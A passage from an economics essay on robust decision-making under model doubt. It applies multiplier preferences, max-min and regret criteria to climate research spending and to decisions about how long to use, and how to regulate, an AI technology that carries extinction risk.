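A detection error calculation fixes the amount of doubt, but Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* lets it change with experience. The decision maker has several structured models and weights them by Bayes' rule. She computes the multiplier value of each action under each model and takes the weighted average. When at least one of her models explains past outcomes well, she penalizes the opponent more for departing from them, which means she doubts them less. When they all fit badly, she lowers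 the penalty.

A decision maker's long-run behaviour depends on how strictly she judges the fit of her models. If she is too lenient, she blames poor predictions on chance, stops worrying about misspecification and eventually maximises expected utility. If she is too demanding, she treats a few early failures as strong evidence against her models and eventually follows the max-min rule over a very wide set of models. A decision maker between these extremes judges her models with a likelihood ratio test, as a statistician would. If her behaviour settles down, she ends up with multiplier preferences, and her remaining doubt matches how badly her best model fits.

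Lanzani shows that only this middle standard both guarantees at least the max-min payoff in the long run even if all the models are wrong and loses no payoff if one of them is right. This result justifies moderate doubt better than a conventional 10% threshold does, though it assumes that the decision maker faces the same problem many times and sees the outcomes.

The decision-maker may also never settle on one policy. For example, when a central bank follows a conservative policy, its models explain the outcomes well, so its doubts fade and it tries a more aggressive policy. Its models predict the results of that policy poorly, so its doubts return and it goes back to the conservative one. This cycle is dangerous because good predictions under one policy reduce the bank's doubts about a different policy, which it has not tried recently.

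### Checking a robust policy for climate research

At a summer school in August 2026, Hansen recommended that analysts using these methods vary the penalties and inspect the worst-case distribution at each setting. He said they should then switch on one source of doubt at a time, compare the results with those from all sources together, and work out how much of the total effect comes from each source.

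Barnett and colleagues' climate model shows what such checks can reveal. In the model, a planner chooses how much carbon to emit and how to divide output among consumption, ordinary investment and research into clean energy. She starts with equal weights on 144 climate models. At some point between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming, she will learn how severe further damage will be. Research may produce a technology that ends the need for fossil fuels, and the chance of this in any year rises with the stock of knowledge.

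Barnett and colleagues do not think researchers should choose society's level of doubt, so they report results for several penalties, where a lower penalty means more doubt. The table gives the share of output that the planner initially spends on research under each penalty.

| Source of doubt switched on | Research share, penalty 0.1 | Research share, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 0.63% |
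| Climate models | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| Economic damage | 0.67% | 0.71% |
| Productivity of capital | 0.61% | 0.58% |
| Clean technology | 1.23% | 2.23% |
| All four | 1.44% | 3.34% |

With all four doubts and the lower penalty, research spending is more than five times as high as with no doubts, while emissions fall by only 9%. Doubt has two opposing effects on research spending. In the worst case the breakthrough comes later, which makes research less attractive. But a breakthrough would free the planner from most of her other worries about the climate, and she values that more the more she doubts her model. Over this range of penalties, the second effect is stronger.

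More doubt raises the research share only up to a point. In a simplified version where the breakthrough is the only uncertain event, and where a lower penalty means more doubt, the share rises from 0.75% with no doubt to 2.83% at a penalty of 0.05 and 2.88% at 0.01, then drops to 1.55% at 0.007. An analyst who tried only the first two penalties in the table would wrongly conclude that more doubt always calls for more research.

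The worst-case distributions help in deciding which of these settings to take seriously. At a penalty of 0.05, the average climate sensitivity in the full model rises only from 1.86 to 1.95, which few climate scientists would find strange. The chance that the breakthrough comes before the news about damage falls from 60% to 22%. In the simplified version, the median wait for a breakthrough rises from 33 years to 66. Someone who finds 66 years too pessimistic has a reason to prefer the higher penalty, at which the median is 43 years. A detection error calculation would help little here, because the breakthrough can happen only once and so there is no series of past cases to test.

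Switching on each source of doubt separately shows that doubt about technology matters most and that disagreement among the climate models hardly matters. It also helps to separate doubt from risk aversion. Barnett and colleagues note that if every source carries the same penalty, and the weighting of climate models is left aside, their planner behaves like one who trusts the model but has a risk aversion of 11 or 21. This equivalence no longer holds when the planner doubts only one part of the model.

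However, the separate effects do not add up to the total. At the lower penalty, the four sources' separate effects on research spending sum to 1.64 percentage points, but together the sources raise it by 2.71. About 40% of the increase comes from interactions. For example, doubt about damage makes a breakthrough more valuable to a planner who already doubts its timing. Hansen recommends dividing this remainder among the sources with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The analyst adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase each one produces.

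## How the method applies to decisions about AI

Hansen and Sargent developed the method for macroeconomics. The research page on Hansen's website lists papers up to June 2026, including the climate model from the previous section and work on carbon prices and reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon, but none on artificial intelligence. Other economists and some lawyers have applied worst-case reasoning to AI, mostly using their own criteria. A simple model of AI and extinction shows how Hansen and Sargent's criteria would apply to decisions about AI.

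### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a risk d of extinction. A person's utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, and death gives a utility of zero. In this model all the growth and danger arrive at once, so the number of years T measures how intensively society uses AI.

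Jones sets the growth rate g at 10%, about five times the historical American rate. He sets the value of a year of life, v, at six times a year's consumption, because Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year. He tries extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up".

The expected payoff is the chance of survival times the utility of the survivors, e^(−dT)(v + gT). Setting its derivative to zero gives

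T = 1/d − v/g.

With a risk of 1%, the best T is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and humanity faces a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk of 2%, the formula gives a negative number, so the planner never starts. Few people could choose between these two made-up numbers, yet they lead to opposite policies.

The following illustration applies robust criteria to Jones's model, which he did not do. Suppose a planner takes 1% as her baseline but follows the max-min rule over every risk up to some bound. A higher risk lowers the payoff at any T above zero, so the worst case is always the bound. She stops after 6.7 years if the bound is 1.5%, and never starts if it is 1.67%, which is g/v. The table gives the expected payoff of three policies under three possible risks.

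| Policy | Risk 1% | Risk 1.5% | Risk 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Stop after 6.7 years | 6.24 | 6.03 | 5.83 |
| Stop after 40 years | 6.70 | 5.49 | 4.49 |

If the baseline is right, stopping at 6.7 years gives up about two thirds of what AI could have added. If the risk is 1.5%, running AI for 40 years is worse than never having started.

Doubt about the benefits matters as well. If AI raises growth by only 6%, the planner doesn't start even at a risk of 1%.

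The decision now depends on the bound, and a detection error calculation does little to set it. After 40 years of AI use, the chance that humanity has survived is 67% if the annual risk of extinction is 1% and 51% if it is 1.67%. A likelihood ratio test picks the lower risk if humanity survives and the higher one if it doesn't, and it is wrong about 42% of the time. A longer record hardly helps because extinction happens at most once, and even with unlimited time the test is wrong about 41% of the time. With 40 years of data, a risk of 5% a year would still meet the 10% detection error target from the previous section, and a planner who included that risk among the possibilities would never start using AI.

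A further problem is that nobody can run the test after an extinction. Anyone who reads the result has survived, so they will find that the evidence favours the lower risk, though only by odds of 1.3 to 1. The bound on d has to come from other evidence, such as near misses or an understanding of how the systems work, and in the end from judgement.

Multiplier preferences replace the bound with the penalty θ. If a year of life today counts as 6 units of payoff and the baseline risk is 1%, the best stopping time becomes

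T = (θ/g) log(1 + g/(dθ)) − v/g.

This is 40 years when θ is infinite, 31 when θ is 50, 21 when θ is 20, and 9 when θ is 10. When θ is below about 6.3, the planner never starts. The change is more gradual than under the max-min rule, but θ is no easier to choose than the bound was.

Doubt and risk aversion can produce the same choices, so a planner with a θ of 10 behaves exactly like one who trusts the 1% risk figure, has a risk aversion of 1.1 (log utility is 1), and values a year of life at 8.2 years' consumption. Jones found that risk aversion has a large effect on the best T. With a risk aversion of 2 and a trusted risk of 1%, it falls from 40 years to 4.5.

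### Whose estimate to adopt

Experts disagree about the dangers of AI, so governments don't have a single baseline. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI in which the 75th percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th. Florian Mudekereza's work suggests that averaging such estimates is hard to reconcile with a concern for misspecification.

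*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) opens with the example of AI regulation, although its worked applications are in medicine, finance and macroeconomics. In the paper, a social planner chooses a policy for people who differ in their tastes and in the models they find plausible. She suspects that all their models are wrong, and she uses the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and his colleagues. Multiplier preferences are the special case of this criterion with one structured model.

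The planner must also respect a limited kind of unanimity. If everyone ranks the possible outcomes of two policies in the same order, and each person expects the first policy to do better under every model they find plausible, the planner must prefer it too. This condition makes the planner's utility a weighted sum of everyone's utilities and limits the planner to models that individuals hold or mixtures of those models. Within these limits, the planner adopts the set of models that yields the highest welfare under the best policy for that set.

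*Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, a revised version from February 2026, states an impossibility result. Under several desirable conditions, a utilitarian planner who puts robustness first never aggregates beliefs and instead acts as a dictator who imposes one person's belief, and so a single model, on society.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of the bad outcome under the bold policy from earlier sections at 5% and another puts it at 15%. Adding models to the planner's set can only lower her worst case, so she prefers a set with a single model. With a θ of 30, the bold policy is worth 7.53 under the first expert's model and 3.12 under the second's, an average of 5.32. Under the averaged model, which puts the chance of the bad outcome at 10%, the policy is worth 5.24. The multiplier value of a mixed model is never above the average of the separate values, so it can't exceed the value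 under the better of the two models. Mudekereza adds that such a planner regards a mixture as a "statistical artifact", with less support than either expert's own model.

In this example she adopts the 5% model, because the highest welfare she can achieve under the other model is 5, from the cautious policy. This result is awkward for AI, because a planner who selects models by the welfare she can achieve under them will tend to favor optimistic ones, which is not what people expect from a cautious regulator. The selection step looks like the most questionable assumption in the argument, and a government could reasonably reject it.

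Mudekereza also considers a planner who keeps every model that the individuals have in common. The planner's social belief is then a mixture of the experts' models, but the weights change with the policy she is evaluating. For example, she might give the pessimist's model more weight when evaluating a rapid release of a new system than a slow one. Mudekereza attributes the conflict between robustness and aggregation to these changes in the weights.

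A stable average is possible under stronger conditions. The planner must respect unanimity even when choosing between policies whose outcomes people rank differently. People must have different tastes, and at least some of them must share a plausible model. The sets of plausible models also need a particular shape. In the main case, each person has a reference model and counts as plausible every model within a fixed relative entropy of it, and the limits are just wide enough for all the sets to share a single model, which is a weighted average of the reference models.

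One expert might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%. If both use the same limit on relative entropy, then as that limit rises, their sets of plausible models first meet at 3.9%. For that to happen, the optimist must accept as plausible a figure 39 times her own. Experts who disagree this much may not be so flexible. However, Mudekereza measures relative entropy here in the opposite direction from Hansen and Sargent, averaging under the reference model, so even an expert whose own model rules out a catastrophe can admit models that allow one.

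The weights depend on confidence. A person with a smaller set of plausible models gets more weight, and one who considers only her own model plausible either dictates the social belief or has no influence. This makes sense if confidence reflects knowledge, but it would give overconfident experts too much weight in a field where nobody has a long record of successful forecasts.

### Regulating firms that know more than the regulator

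Jones and Mudekereza leave out the companies that build the technology. A company usually learns about its systems before any regulator does, and it may accept more danger because it keeps much of the profit and bears only part of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo study how a regulator can regulate such a company without knowing what it will learn.

In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The firm chooses how far to develop or deploy it and can't undo what it has done. The regulator and the firm initially assign the same probability to the technology being harmful, and both learn as development proceeds. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator and is less risk averse. The regulator can tax or subsidise each level of development, or forbid the firm from going beyond some level. She wants the rule with the highest worst-case payoff across all the ways the firm might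 learn.

*Robust Technology Regulation* proposes a sandbox with a hard limit on development. The firm pays no marginal tax up to the limit and may not go past it. The limit is the point at which the regulator would stop if she controlled development with only her own information, and it changes as she learns. An earlier version of the paper (2024) specifies that the limit should respond only to changes in the regulator's belief, so a firm can't loosen it by growing more optimistic.

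The proof starts from the possibility that the firm learns nothing beyond what the regulator knows. In that case no rule can do better than the regulator running development herself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The sandbox does guarantee that much. If the firm stops before the limit, it must have learned something discouraging, and the regulator, who is more cautious, would also have stopped had she known it. If the firm reaches the limit, the regulator gets what she would have chosen anyway.

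Without a robust rule, the worst way for the firm to learn is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. As each stage passes without a disaster, the firm's confidence rises just enough for it to continue, though the regulator would want to stop if she held the same belief. A harmful technology can then advance much too far. This pattern is likely whenever the harm would come as a single large event, because the absence of a catastrophe always seems to be evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on making AI safe by releasing it gradually and learning from experience, and reply that a little learning can be worse than none.

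Bayesian models of AI regulation, such as those of Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman or of João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, assume that everyone knows the learning process and that the firm has no private information. A tax can be the best policy in those models, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that taxes and badly placed quotas can fail when the firm learns in some other way.

Their rule guards against a worst case, as Hansen and Sargent's does, but it protects the regulator from a different kind of ignorance. She doesn't know what the firm will learn or, in a stronger version of the result, how much risk it will accept. She trusts her initial probability that the technology is harmful, which Hansen and Sargent's planner would doubt. The rule also has no relative entropy term and no penalty, so a bizarre learning process counts as much as an ordinary one.

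Koh and Sanguanmoo give a reason for using a hard limit, and a robust calculation could help the regulator decide where to set it. In the Jones example, a regulator who trusts the 1% figure would set the limit at 40 years, while one who allows for risks up to 1.5% would set it at 6.7 years. The hard limit stops the firm from exceeding the number she picks, but it doesn't correct a wrong number. She also needs to cap something she can measure, and computing power or the number of users is easier to measure than how dangerous a system is.

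### Catastrophes on both sides

Legal scholars have debated worst cases more directly. Matthew Tokson has used the maximin principle to argue for regulating AI. Nobody can give credible odds for an AI catastrophe, so on this view governments should pick the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which is strict regulation. The standard objection, found in Cass Sunstein's writing on maximin, is that eliminating one worst case can be very expensive and can create other dangers.

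Maximin in this legal sense compares worst outcomes, whereas the max-min rule compares lowest expected payoffs. If regulation prevents the catastrophe, maximin recommends it even if it eliminates most of the benefits of AI. Multiplier preferences behave the same way only as θ approaches zero. At higher values of θ, the opponent incurs a penalty for making a remote catastrophe likely, so the comparison also depends on the benefits lost to regulation and the plausibility of the danger.

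Sunstein's second point is a harder problem for maximin, which gives no way to choose between regulating and not regulating if both can end in disaster. Strict rules in one country might let a less careful rival build the most powerful systems first. A halt could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Jones finds that if AI lowers mortality, even a very risk-averse planner may accept a large extinction risk, because lives gained and lives lost are measured in the same units.

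In an example with invented numbers, not regulating AI yields 10 and regulating it yields 5 unless a catastrophe occurs, which causes a loss of 1,000 under either policy. The baseline chance of catastrophe is 0.2% without regulation and 0.1% with it.

| Penalty θ | Value of not regulating | Value of regulating |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 200 | −44 | −23 |
| 20 | −876 | −862 |

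A planner who trusts the baseline doesn't regulate, but one with enough doubt to set θ below about 380 does. At that threshold, the worst-case chance of catastrophe is 2.8% without regulation and 1.4% with it. As θ falls towards zero, the values of regulating and not regulating both approach −1,000, so in the limit they tie, as they do under maximin.

Doubt favours regulation here only because the baseline makes a catastrophe less likely under regulation. If the two probabilities were swapped, no amount of doubt would favour regulation. So the penalty gives Tokson and Sunstein something specific to argue about, namely which policy makes a catastrophe more likely and by how much. But they would be arguing about the difference between 0.1% and 0.2%, and nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI that precisely. A catastrophe that the baseline leaves out would not affect the choice between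 the policies, however low θ was.

### Working without a single baseline

Some approaches do not commit to a baseline model. Robert Lempert and other researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making, in which analysts simulate a few candidate policies in hundreds or thousands of scenarios. They look for the combinations of conditions that make a policy fail, revise the policy, and show officials the remaining trade-offs. They often score a policy by its regret, meaning how much worse it performs in a given scenario than the best policy for that scenario.

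The choice among the three policies in the Jones example changes if the analyst wants to limit regret. Over risks of 1%, 1.5% and 2%, the max-min policy is never to start AI, which guarantees a payoff of 6. Its largest regret is 0.70, because it misses the gains if the risk turns out to be 1%. The largest regret is 1.51 for running AI for 40 years and 0.47 for stopping after 6.7 years, so an analyst who wanted to limit regret would choose the latter.

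Robust Decision Making needs no penalty parameter, and it shows officials which assumptions would make their policy fail. But the analyst still has to choose which scenarios to run, and has no measure like relative entropy for judging whether their range is too wide. With AI, the scenarios that matter most may be ones nobody has thought to simulate. Hansen and Sargent's opponent has a similar limitation, but it can search every model near the baseline without anyone having to list them.

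Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose that governments build the capacity to regulate before they decide what the rules should be, an approach they call radical optionality. For example, a government would want staff who can evaluate advanced systems, along with legal powers to get information from companies and act on it quickly. This plan is meant to reduce uncertainty, whereas a robust rule is meant for making decisions while the uncertainty remains.

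The Jones model can be used to estimate how much learning the risk could be worth. Suppose a planner thinks that risks of 1% and 2% are equally likely. If she has to decide now how long to run AI, her best choice is to stop after about 7.5 years, which raises her expected payoff from 6 without AI to 6.04. If she can find out the true risk first, she runs AI for 40 years if it is 1% and never starts if it is 2%, and her expected payoff is 6.35. Knowing the risk makes the expected gain from AI about ten times as large.

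This calculation assumes that the government can learn the risk before the danger arrives. It would learn very little from years without a catastrophe, so it would need another kind of evidence and enough time to use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's sandbox could provide the time, because a hard limit stops development from going further while the regulator learns. A regulator with better information could raise or lower the limit sooner.
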